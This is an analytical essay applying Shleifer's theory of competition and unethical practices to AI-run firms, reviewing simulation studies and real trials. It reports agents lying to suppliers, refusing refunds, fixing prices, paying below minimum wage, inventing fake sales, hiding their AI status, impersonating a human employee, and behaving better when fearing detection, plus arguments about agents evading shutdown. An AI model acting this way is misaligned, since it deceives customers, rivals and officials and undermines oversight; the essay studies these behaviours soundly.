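In July 2026 Andon Labs ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Arena against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Some press accounts confuse this contest with another test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a year of competition, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says it won with that amount. The record comes from Vending-Bench 2, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as testing one agent at a time. The Japanese site TechFeed reports the two results separately. In the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200.

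GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid more in refunds. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. But the saving was small. If the $655 also covers six runs, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, which an agent that is good at the rest of the business can easily absorb.

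Opus 5 also made up competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers, which could have saved it much more than the refunds did. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one.

Results for other models are mixed. Andon Labs had found deceptive conduct by Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels and showed no deception that the company could find, but performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' conduct. Opus 4.8's weaker results fit the idea that honesty reduces profits. But according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Sam Altman, the head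 of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, said that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

These models differ in skill as well as honesty, so a ranking can't show how much money honesty costs. A better test would be to run the same model twice in the same market, once with an instruction to pay justified refunds and once without.

### What rivals wrote to each other

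The most careful measurements come from Li and colleagues, one of whom is a co-founder of Andon Labs. They analyzed 2,583 emails between rival agents in 20 runs of the Arena, which involved 13 models. A language model classified each email, and a program checked its factual claims against the simulation's records. They labeled 12.6% of the emails "misaligned," meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. Repeating the process with two other models as judges gave 11.5% and 10.4%. Every run had some of these emails, and 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one.

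The 12.6% doesn't measure how often agents cut costs by cheating, because it leaves out refunds and messages to suppliers. About a fifth of the misaligned emails were about fixing prices. About two thirds contained false factual claims, many of which may have been mistakes. For example, agents told rivals they had made payments when they hadn't. They could have checked the bank record, and in 73% of these cases they had looked at it within the previous simulated day. In the 131 emails with false claims that the researchers could check, they never found clear confirmation in the agents' reasoning that the agents intended to deceive, though they saw only summaries of that reasoning.

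An agent was more likely to send a rival a misaligned email if that rival had recently sent it one. The odds were 1.65 times as high, so a 10% chance would rise to about 15.5%. The agents were answering each other's emails, so even if this is misconduct spreading between competitors, it differs from the spread Shleifer describes, in which owners copy a practice because it has lowered the market price.

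The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times higher when an agent was short of stock. That link was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when either of the other models judged the emails. Falling revenue, which is closer to what Shleifer has in mind, made no detectable difference, but the researchers could measure the trend for only 196 emails. Models that made more money in the single-player version were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails. Those earnings come from runs without rivals, so they don't show whether misconduct helped an agent win in the Arena.

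Competition lowered the agents' income. Twelve models made an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena. Comparing how the same models treated customers and suppliers in the two settings could test whether lower income made them less ethical. Emails between rivals can't be used for this comparison because an agent working alone has no rivals.

### Training models to win customers

Competition could also affect AI models through training, if companies keep adjusting them to sell more. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real electronics products, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

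*Moloch's Bargain* reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The rise in deception is small in absolute terms. Llama misrepresented the product in 2.28% of its pitches before training and 2.60% after training with text feedback, or about three more pitches in every thousand. The 6.3% means that Llama's trained version won about 56% of contests against the untrained one, when an equal match would be 50%, not that total sales grew.

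The two headline figures also come from different training methods.

| Model and method | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% to 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |

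Misrepresentation rose in all four cases. But Qwen became more deceptive while gaining almost no customers, so it is doubtful that deception wins customers. When the models wrote social media posts instead, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen with text feedback and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

This is evidence about persuasion rather than costs. Prices didn't fall, and no firm in the experiment became poorer. But it suggests how a company could end up with a slightly less honest sales agent without intending to.

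### Goals, targets and threats

An agent's instructions can change its conduct without any competition. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models company documents with ambiguous warning signs, such as a run of workplace accidents that a safety coordinator had played down. In some trials, the instructions included a paragraph telling the model to maximize the company's profitability. With that paragraph, models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases instead of 74.4%. Three of the eight models barely changed their behavior.

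Telling models to maximize growth or efficiency had a similar effect to telling them to maximize profit, while a goal that mentioned only safety had almost no effect. A monopoly could give its agents any of these goals, so a profit goal could worsen their conduct even without competition.

#### When the target is below the legal cost

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), AI agents faced a situation closer to that of a shoe workshop whose price has fallen below the cost of adult labor. They set wages over 30 periods and had to keep labor costs near a target. The legal minimum wage was 2,320 yuan. In one group, the target fell in steps to 2,200 yuan, which no employer could meet legally. In a control group, the target stayed at its initial level.

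None of the eight models broke the law in the control group. In the other group, all eight obeyed it for the first 20 periods, but in the last ten, when the target was illegal, five paid less than the minimum. Qwen3-Max did so every time, and the other four did so between 47% and 70% of the time. GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never did.

The matched control makes this good evidence that the pressure caused the violations. The violations appeared suddenly, as they would through the exit channel if a falling price left an honest firm unable to cover its costs. However, the agents had no rivals. The pressure came from an employer's target, and an agent that missed it didn't go out of business.

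In another task, agents managed investments under a limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. In one set of cases, no model exceeded the limit when a user asked it to, but two models exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time when given only a target for returns. A firm that tests whether its agent refuses improper requests could miss the agent's main weakness.

#### Fake sales between coffee roasters

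Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, simulated a supply chain with two farmers, two coffee roasters and two retailers, all run by AI agents trying to maximize their profits. They saw no misconduct in their main runs, which lasted 90 simulated days. But they were mainly interested in schemes between the two roasters, and the agent being tested, which ran one roaster, never traded with or messaged the other.

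In the next set of 30-day simulations, both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced. No model had reached that level without a target. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, but neither would be better off.

The scheme needs a willing partner. Other models usually agreed, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same target, refused because the sales would have no economic substance. In further runs, the researchers replaced the revenue target with a profit target. The roasters could also meet this target with inflated trades, until an accounting rule marked down unsold stock at the end.

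| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, stock not marked down | Profit target, stock marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The fake sales could also hurt the real business. In one run, a roaster refused orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the overpriced coffee it was keeping on its books.

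With three runs per condition, the exact rates mean little, but the accounting rule and the instructions clearly mattered. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud stopped the inflated trades. The agents then tried to meet the target by other means, such as selling below cost.

These results resemble Shleifer's account of companies that inflate their earnings because they fear a takeover or a shortage of cash. But here the fraud required the two competitors to cooperate, so stronger rivalry between them might have prevented it.

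#### Survival pressure and harmful memes

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated online community, where popular posts earned points. Some memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or made false claims about a public figure. Models working alone without pressure chose harmful memes about 43% of the time on average. The average was about 58% when they faced elimination for doing badly, and the rate rose for every model. The researchers found that the elimination rule mattered more than the reward or the threatening language.

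They also ran a tournament in which all ten models competed and had access to each other's scores. The models chose harmful memes about 46% of the time on average, which is closer to the rate without pressure than to the rate with it. This comparison is rough because the tournament had other rules, including a penalty when several agents posted in the same community. Still, it suggests that the threat of elimination affected the models more than the presence of rivals did.

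The three agents that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose the most came last. The researchers designed the game so that harmful memes earned less on average, which makes this result less encouraging. Moderators removed some harmful memes, and the instructions included a warning about this. Refusing to post them therefore did not put an agent at a disadvantage in the long run, whereas an owner who refuses to use child labor has higher costs than his rivals.

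Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after moderators removed one of their posts, compared with 34.5% after a round with no removal. The researchers conclude that the penalty doesn't deter agents. But agents that choose harmful memes more often also have more posts removed, so much of the gap may reflect which agents were penalized rather than how they responded.

### Missing rules and suspicious models

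Real businesses operate under laws, and their managers usually have some instructions about conduct. The Arena's instructions didn't cover deception or collusion. According to TechRepublic, agents that reported a rival got an automatic reply that management might or might not act, and management never did. In terms of the shoe example, the expected penalty was zero. So the Arena shows what some models do when nobody sets limits, and they might behave much better in a supervised company.

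It is uncertain how much a rule would help. A one-sentence rule stopped the inflated coffee trades, but El and Zou found that training models for competitive success made them less truthful even when they were instructed to be truthful.

Models may also realize that they are in a test. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* suggests that the models in the Opus 5 contest knew it was a simulation. A model that knows this might cheat more freely, as people do in a game of bluff, or behave better because it expects someone to check. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes that model as more aligned than earlier ones but also "Scared of getting caught." If fear of detection explains its better conduct, the improvement might disappear where detection is unlikely.

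### Shops with real customers

Trials with real money avoid some of these problems, but the agents in them have so far had trouble making money. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an AI agent in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Observer, it lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Anthropic suggested that the model was too eager to be nice. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company's agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit and that none had made a meaningful profit.

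These early agents had almost the opposite fault from the later ones in the Arena. The vending business became profitable after Andon Labs and Anthropic updated the system and added other agents, including an AI chief executive. By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson was telling Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and a vending machine inside a friendly company's office faces little competition.

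Andon Labs has also opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent named Luna. Observer reports that Luna estimated the shop's costs at about $14,300 a month and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. In some phone interviews for jobs at the shop, Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI because it expected that telling them would put off good applicants. Another agent, Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, impersonated an Andon employee when applying for an alcohol license because it believed officials would give priority to a human.

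Luna's silence resembles a cost-cutting practice, since honesty might have made hiring slower or more expensive. But neither case shows pressure from rival shops. Andon Labs pays for Luna's losses and hopes to keep the shop open for its full three-year lease, so falling prices can't force Luna to choose between cheating and closing. The company also formally employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay, so Luna has less room to save money at their expense.

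In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up businesses and run them for real customers, competing to earn the most. There are 15 businesses, including a translation service and one that sells printed funeral programs. All of them have lost money, from $18 to $503 each and about $2,700 in total. They have made 12 sales between them, and ten have made none. With so few customers, the agents have had little chance to save money by cheating them.

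## Do the theory's assumptions hold for firms run by AI?

Shleifer's theory is about people who own firms, dislike a practice and can't afford to avoid it. In an AI-run firm, AI agents make the everyday decisions, and a human owner may know little about them. Some firms may one day have no human owner. For many of the theory's assumptions, we have only inference or research on related questions to go on.

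### An owner who leaves the decisions to an agent

Suppose Ben, who will give up half his income to avoid hiring children, puts an AI agent in charge of his shoe workshop. He still receives the profits, so when the price of shoes falls, the income channel should affect him as before. But he no longer hires anyone himself, which may change how much he is willing to give up.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people cheat more through machines. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting a higher die roll, and they either reported it themselves or had a machine do it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, one of the research institutes involved, reports the share who stayed honest in its summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence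 can increase dishonest behavior*.

| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By training the machine on the reports of an honest, a partly honest or a dishonest person | About half |
| By setting a seven-point scale between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. The last figure may exaggerate this, since someone who picks a middle setting may not consider it a lie. The participants had no rivals, so the studies can't show whether competition adds to the effect.

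If owners react in the same way, delegation lowers *s*, the share of income an owner will give up to avoid a practice. If it halves Ben's share from 0.5 to 0.25, he adopts the practice when the price of shoes falls below $16 instead of $12. The practice would spread sooner, although Ben is no poorer.

An owner also can't refuse a practice he never hears about, so Ben's workshop could use practices he objects to. In So's experiment, instructing models to maximize profit made them less willing to alert the board and led them to rate the same risks as less severe. Without the instruction, they almost never rated a risk "low" (0.3% of ratings), but with it they sometimes did.

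### Agents that do as they are told

Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and machines carry out instructions. The people could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, people complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. A firm that replaces its staff with AI agents therefore loses the employees who would have refused to cheat.

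Köbis and colleagues point out that the participants who wrote these instructions didn't always ask for more cheating from a machine than from a person. The gap in compliance is the firmer result, but it may not last. The models in the study, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old, and some newer models refuse more often. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, refused when a rival coffee roaster proposed fake sales.

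Owners can also forbid cheating. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, this worked best when the user forbade the exact kind of cheating, and general appeals to ethics worked less well. This suggests that Ben would have to think of each practice in advance. "Hire nobody under 15" would probably protect children better than "behave ethically", but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying leather from a tannery that employs children.

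Unlike Shleifer's owners, an AI agent has no household to support. If it has been trained never to hire children, it has no obvious reason to start hiring them when the price of shoes falls from $17 to $10.20. It would then behave like Dewatripont and Tirole's suppliers, whose concern for ethics doesn't depend on their income.

Agents do respond to some kinds of pressure, however. In the simulations, several broke the minimum wage law once no legal wage could meet their target. Repeated failure may have a similar effect. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an earlier study by the same team, in which repeated failure was the only pressure that made agents cheat more. The researchers told coding agents that their last three attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticized them. Falling profits could likewise lead to missed targets and complaints from Ben,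 and his agent would then behave as if it had an income to lose.

### Replacing a model that refuses

Models differ a great deal in how they respond to an owner's wishes. In So's experiment, the profit instruction made OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini dismiss risks over 15 percentage points more often, but it didn't change how often Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so. Even a model that never gives in, though, won't keep children out of the workshop if Ben can replace it.

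AI developers also differ in how much they let customers adjust their models' behavior. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) summarizes some of their policies. OpenAI and Anthropic each have some rules that no customer can override, and let customers adjust other behavior. Google lets developers who use its models vary the filters for several kinds of harmful content but always blocks certain core harms. xAI puts more weight on the user's control, within legal and safety limits.

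A model that refuses is therefore less like Dan, who owns his workshop, than like a scrupulous manager who works for Dan's less scrupulous neighbor. If the neighbor dismisses the manager, he has to find another, and the manager may talk to a newspaper. Switching to another company's model, by contrast, could take an afternoon. This is an inference, and it assumes that a capable model that would not refuse is for sale.

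### Competition between the companies that make the models

If owners choose models partly by what the models will do for them, Shleifer's argument may apply to developers too. Owners in a competitive industry may want an agent that cuts costs by any means. A developer whose model refuses would lose them as customers, much as a strict garage in New York loses drivers with polluting cars. But owners who expect heavy fines would want an agent that keeps them out of trouble. Competition between developers may therefore make models more or less scrupulous, depending on how well the law works against the firms that use them.

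Developers can also save money and time by doing less safety work. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition has already eroded safety. Programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read and check. Developers then moved to deep learning, which produces programs that learn from examples or by playing against themselves, and even their makers often can't explain what they do. Hendrycks is right that developers gave up some control for better performance. But they might all have switched even without rivals, because the new methods could do far more.

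Anthropic offers a closer parallel. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A lead works like a rent here, since a company that is well ahead can pause for a while without losing its lead. Shleifer would expect such a company to keep its principles longest.

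The Staffordshire potters also believed that restraint by some firms would fail unless the rest joined them. But a company might use its rivals as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway, and a change in its written policy doesn't show that its conduct got worse.

### When one model runs many firms

The theory assumes that firms decide separately and give in to competitive pressure one by one. Firms run by the same AI model may not behave this way, because whatever leads one firm to hire children could lead them all to do it.

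Suppose each of 100 human owners has a one-in-20 chance of deciding to hire children this year, whatever the others do. About five will do so. If their workshops are already busy and can't expand, the price of shoes will hardly change. Suppose instead that all 100 workshops use the same AI model, and there is a one-in-20 chance that its latest version has a fault that leads it to hire children. The average number of offending workshops is still five, but most likely there will be none. If the fault is there, all 100 will hire children, the price will drop towards $8, and Dan, who manages his own workshop, will have to close.

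The same arrangement can protect children. If the model refuses to hire them in every workshop, its refusal works like a law that covers all the workshops, and no owner can undercut the rest. The developer can also correct a fault everywhere at once, while an inspector has to visit workshops one at a time. However, the owners have a strong reason to leave the arrangement. If every workshop employs adults and shoes sell for $10, the first owner to switch to a model that will hire children makes $2 a pair. Without a penalty for switching, the arrangement lasts only if every capable model refuses.

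Firms that share a model won't behave identically. They give it different instructions and targets, and the simulations show that these affect how it behaves. The firms' conduct would probably be most alike where the developer's rules leave them no choice.

### A firm without a human owner

Any claim about AI-run firms that no person owns is speculation, because every AI-run business tested so far had a company with human owners behind it. If no person owns a firm, nobody's income falls when its profits do, so the income channel doesn't operate. The exit channel still does, because the firm has to pay for leather, rent and the use of its model, and it closes if it can't.

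A firm like this might be more ethical than one with a human owner. At $10.20 a pair, Dan makes 20 cents and has to live on it. An agent without personal expenses could employ adults and sell at $10 a pair for as long as customers kept buying, much as a non-profit organization might.

But with no owner to pay, it can also use all its profits to grow. Suppose shoes sell for $11, and two such firms each sell 1,000 pairs a month. The one that employs adults makes $1,000 a month, and the one that employs children makes $3,000. If a new workshop costs $36,000, the first firm can open one after three years and the second after one. The second firm's expansion then pushes the price down towards the point where the first has to close. Child labor would spread even though neither firm had changed its conduct. Firms with human owners can grow this way too, but owners usually spend some of the profit.

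### Does selection favor agents with fewer scruples?

Hendrycks argues more generally that natural selection operates even outside biology, wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three conditions. They differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and firms copy or buy the ones that do well.

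He then compares a firm that tells its agent never to break the law with a less responsible firm that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it can when doing so is profitable, so it will generally outperform the first. Hendrycks also describes an agent that risks getting caught if the fines don't exceed the profits. In the shoe example, that agent hires children whenever the expected penalty, *f*, is less than $2 a pair. He expects selection to favor agents that also deceive people, resist being switched off and seek power, until humans lose control over them.

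#### When a constraint is worth something

Ao and Wu point out that having fewer options can be an advantage if other people can see that your options are limited. In their model, traders meet in pairs, and each can deal fairly or cheat. In their example, two fair traders earn $3 each and two cheats earn $1 each, while a cheat who meets a fair trader earns $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Selfish traders cheat whenever they can. The rest are willing to deal fairly, but only if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. If this second group makes up 40% of traders, everyone cheats and earns $1.

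Now each trader chooses between an AI agent that can't cheat and one that can, and the other side sees which one they chose. By Ao and Wu's formulas, 70% of the fair-minded traders choose the agent that can't cheat. The other fair-minded traders then deal fairly with those who chose it, so the constraint leaves the fair-minded better off, with average earnings of about $1.31.

Selfish traders benefit even more, because they can cheat everyone who uses a constrained agent, and they earn $2.12. Ao and Wu assume that people who earn more become more common over time, so the fair-minded traders shrink to a sixth of the population, and by then nobody wants the constrained agent. This outcome resembles Hendrycks's prediction, but it happens for a different reason.

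The outcome can be better if traders are allowed to refuse a deal. Everyone might then use the constrained agent and turn away anyone who doesn't, and all would earn $3. But Ao and Wu show that outcomes in which selfish traders do better are still possible.

This helps only against some of the practices in Shleifer's theory. A customer has a good reason to prefer a shop whose agent can't refuse a justified refund. But child labor harms someone outside the deal, so most buyers would gain nothing by refusing to buy from a workshop that uses it.

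#### Breeding instead of evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's argument is not compelling as it stands. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it matters whether someone is directing it. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI to domestic animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, he argues, and can select AI for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive race. He still considers selection dangerous, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he calls it a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things.

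The comparison with dogs is a good reply to the prediction that AI will turn selfish, but a weaker reply to Shleifer, because breeders get the traits they want and some owners want an agent that cuts costs. An agent that hires children because its owner asked for cheaper shoes is being obedient. Unethical practices can spread through obedient agents as long as competition pushes their owners to cut costs.

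### Who would have the money to pay for ethics?

Shleifer's hope for the long run depends on customers and citizens growing richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they would keep growing richer if AI did most of the work.

One argument starts from why economies and governments serve ordinary people at all. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. People can buy what they want mainly because employers need their work. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces most workers, wages shrink, and households lose much of their power as customers unless someone redistributes the income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies may become like some oil-rich states, which depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

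The two problems would make each other worse. Companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence laws, and those laws could help them replace more workers. This could happen even if no AI system plots against anyone.

In the earlier example, growth raised the ethical premium from 60 cents a pair and the expected penalty from 20 cents until together they offset the $2 saved by child labor. Suppose instead that the economy grows just as much, but the gains go to a few owners of AI companies. The owners might gladly pay extra for shoes made by adults, but they don't buy many shoes. The typical shopper's income doesn't rise, so the premium stays at 60 cents. The government may be able to afford more inspectors, but even if the expected penalty grows to 50 cents, hiring children still saves 90 cents a pair.

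Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Shleifer's mechanism could still work for goods that people buy themselves, since their willingness to pay for ethical conduct depends on their own income. It would fail for goods that AI-run firms buy from one another, unless a person had told the buying firms to care about ethics.

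#### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people can vote for a share of the gains. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability, argues that governments can tax AI and redistribute the money, especially to people who lose their jobs. Such taxes may do less economic harm than taxes on human work, because AI may have no real sense of leisure and so less reason to cut back its work when taxed. Humans would also keep the power to elect governments and to regulate.

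Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this, saying that a population living on state payments depends on a government that no longer needs it. This worry is serious, but pensioners in many democracies already live on state payments and have considerable political influence. Unlike in the scenario, however, those states still need other citizens' work.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises other objections. It offers a rough guess that outcomes of this kind are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also argues that people may be able to deal with the problems as they appear, and that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be good because humans are selfish and often incompetent. An extreme concentration of power would also be a problem for Shleifer's argument, since it too would keep the gains from most customers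 and voters.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), another critique, notes that accounts like this one assume, openly or not, that AI will improve without interruption. If progress stalls while firms still need many human workers, wages would keep much of their importance.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that even a huge AI economy might not leave plenty for humans, because AI may compete with them for the land, food and energy they need. It also argues that rights to own and trade would protect humans only while trading with them is worth more to AI than taking what they have, and that the gains from this trade fall to zero as AI stops needing people. This conclusion concerns AI far more capable and independent than today's agents, and it matters for Shleifer's theory only if governments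 can no longer enforce the law against AI-run firms.

### Customers who shop through agents

AI agents may also do the buying. This could make the ethical premium larger or smaller, but any claim about the effect is an inference, because the research on labels is about people who choose for themselves.

An AI shopping agent can read every label, which a tired shopper in front of 40 pairs of shoes won't do. It could ask its user once how much extra she would pay for shoes made without child labor and apply the answer to every purchase. That could narrow the gap between what people say in surveys they would pay for ethical goods and what they pay in shops.

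But a shopper who would pay $3 extra when she sees a label may tell her agent to find the cheapest black shoes in her size, and then she pays no premium. Köbis and colleagues found that people behaved worst when they gave a machine only a general goal. A shopper who asks for a bargain does much the same, and she never has to decide whether to accept child labor.

An agent also can't see inside a workshop, but it may know more about the seller's agent. Ao and Wu mention a proposed standard under which an agent publishes a card listing its identity, provider, version and abilities. The card doesn't yet certify what the agent will refuse to do. If it did so reliably, honest firms could prove what their agents will refuse to do instead of only promising it.

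### Who pays the penalty?

Penalties deter misconduct only if someone can be caught and minds the punishment. AI-run firms may be easier to catch, but deciding whom to punish is harder.

Agents often leave a written record of their reasoning, whereas few human managers write down that they knowingly ignored a danger for money. Eugene Soltes, whose vending-machine study appears in the Harvard Gazette, says these logs can resemble *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that criminal courts look for. A prosecutor might find records like those in So's experiment, where more than 99% acknowledged the risk. When the models were given the profit instruction, 36% of the records then cited it to justify dismissing the risk, compared with 24% that used similar financial reasoning when there was no such instruction.

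The logs have limits as evidence. So cites research that questions whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its decision. Firms may also stop keeping logs once courts start to read them, unless the law requires firms to keep them.

Soltes asks whether responsibility lies with the company that uses the agent, the developer that made the model, or the manager who chose it. He says the most straightforward answer may be to hold the manager responsible, on the assumption that managers will supervise their agents. But if a person has to check every decision, many of the savings disappear.

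Suppose an agent saves a workshop $1 a pair in managers' salaries, and paying a person to check its decisions costs 80 cents a pair. A rival that lets its agent run unchecked has costs 80 cents lower. Leaving out supervision therefore cuts costs, and competition should spread it just as it spreads child labor. Kulveit and colleagues similarly predict that firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that don't. A large enough penalty can keep the practice from spreading. If an unchecked agent brings an expected fine of $1 a pair, paying 80 cents for supervision is worthwhile.

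Agents do seem to take penalties into account. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, simulated a town where a language model played both a company and its three workers. The company, which aimed to maximize profits, cut wages and safety spending. When new laws raised the fines for one abuse, it recalculated the risk and switched to other abuses that the law didn't cover. Workers were still better off than without laws, scoring about 68 on the researchers' welfare index instead of 59, though scores varied widely over six runs of each version. In another version, where corruption overturned 70% of the decisions in the workers' favor, the company filed more than four lawsuits against them per run on average, compared with fewer than one in the honest system.

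A calculating offender in Becker's theory would behave this way. But the researchers gave the company its single-minded aim, so the simulation doesn't show that a typical AI-run firm would do the same.

If no person owns the firm, a fine only reduces the money in its account. The agent running it doesn't go hungry or fear prison, and a firm with thin profits has little to lose by closing. *How to Count AIs* discusses the A-corp, a new legal entity for AI agents. An A-corp would at least give plaintiffs something to sue, but it wouldn't make the agent care about losing a lawsuit.

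Making developers liable would avoid part of the problem. There are far fewer developers than workshops, they have more to lose, and they can change a model's conduct in every firm that uses it. But a developer can't foresee everything a customer will ask for, and liability could punish it for an owner's choices.

| Assumption | With a human owner | Without one | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
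| Someone will give up income to avoid the practice | Holds, but probably more weakly | Fails | The owner still receives the profits, but people cheat more through machines | Evidence from Köbis and colleagues with an owner; inference without one |
| Lower income makes conduct worse | Holds for the owner if it held before; unclear for the agent | Unclear | Agents have no income, but missed targets and repeated failure can change what they do | Simulations and inference |
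| Firms that refuse can't cover their costs and close | Holds | Holds | Every firm has bills to pay | Inference |
| Each firm decides separately | Unclear | Unclear | Many firms may use the same model | Inference |
| Growth makes people pay more for ethics | Unclear | Unclear | It depends on whether the gains reach customers and voters | Argument by Kulveit and colleagues, which others dispute |
| Customers can recognize and reward ethical firms | Unclear | Unclear | Shopping agents could apply a customer's values or ignore them | Inference |
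| A penalty deters whoever makes the decision | Holds if the owner or manager is liable | Unclear | Agents took fines into account in a simulation, but a firm without an owner may have little to lose | Simulation by Wang and colleagues, and inference |
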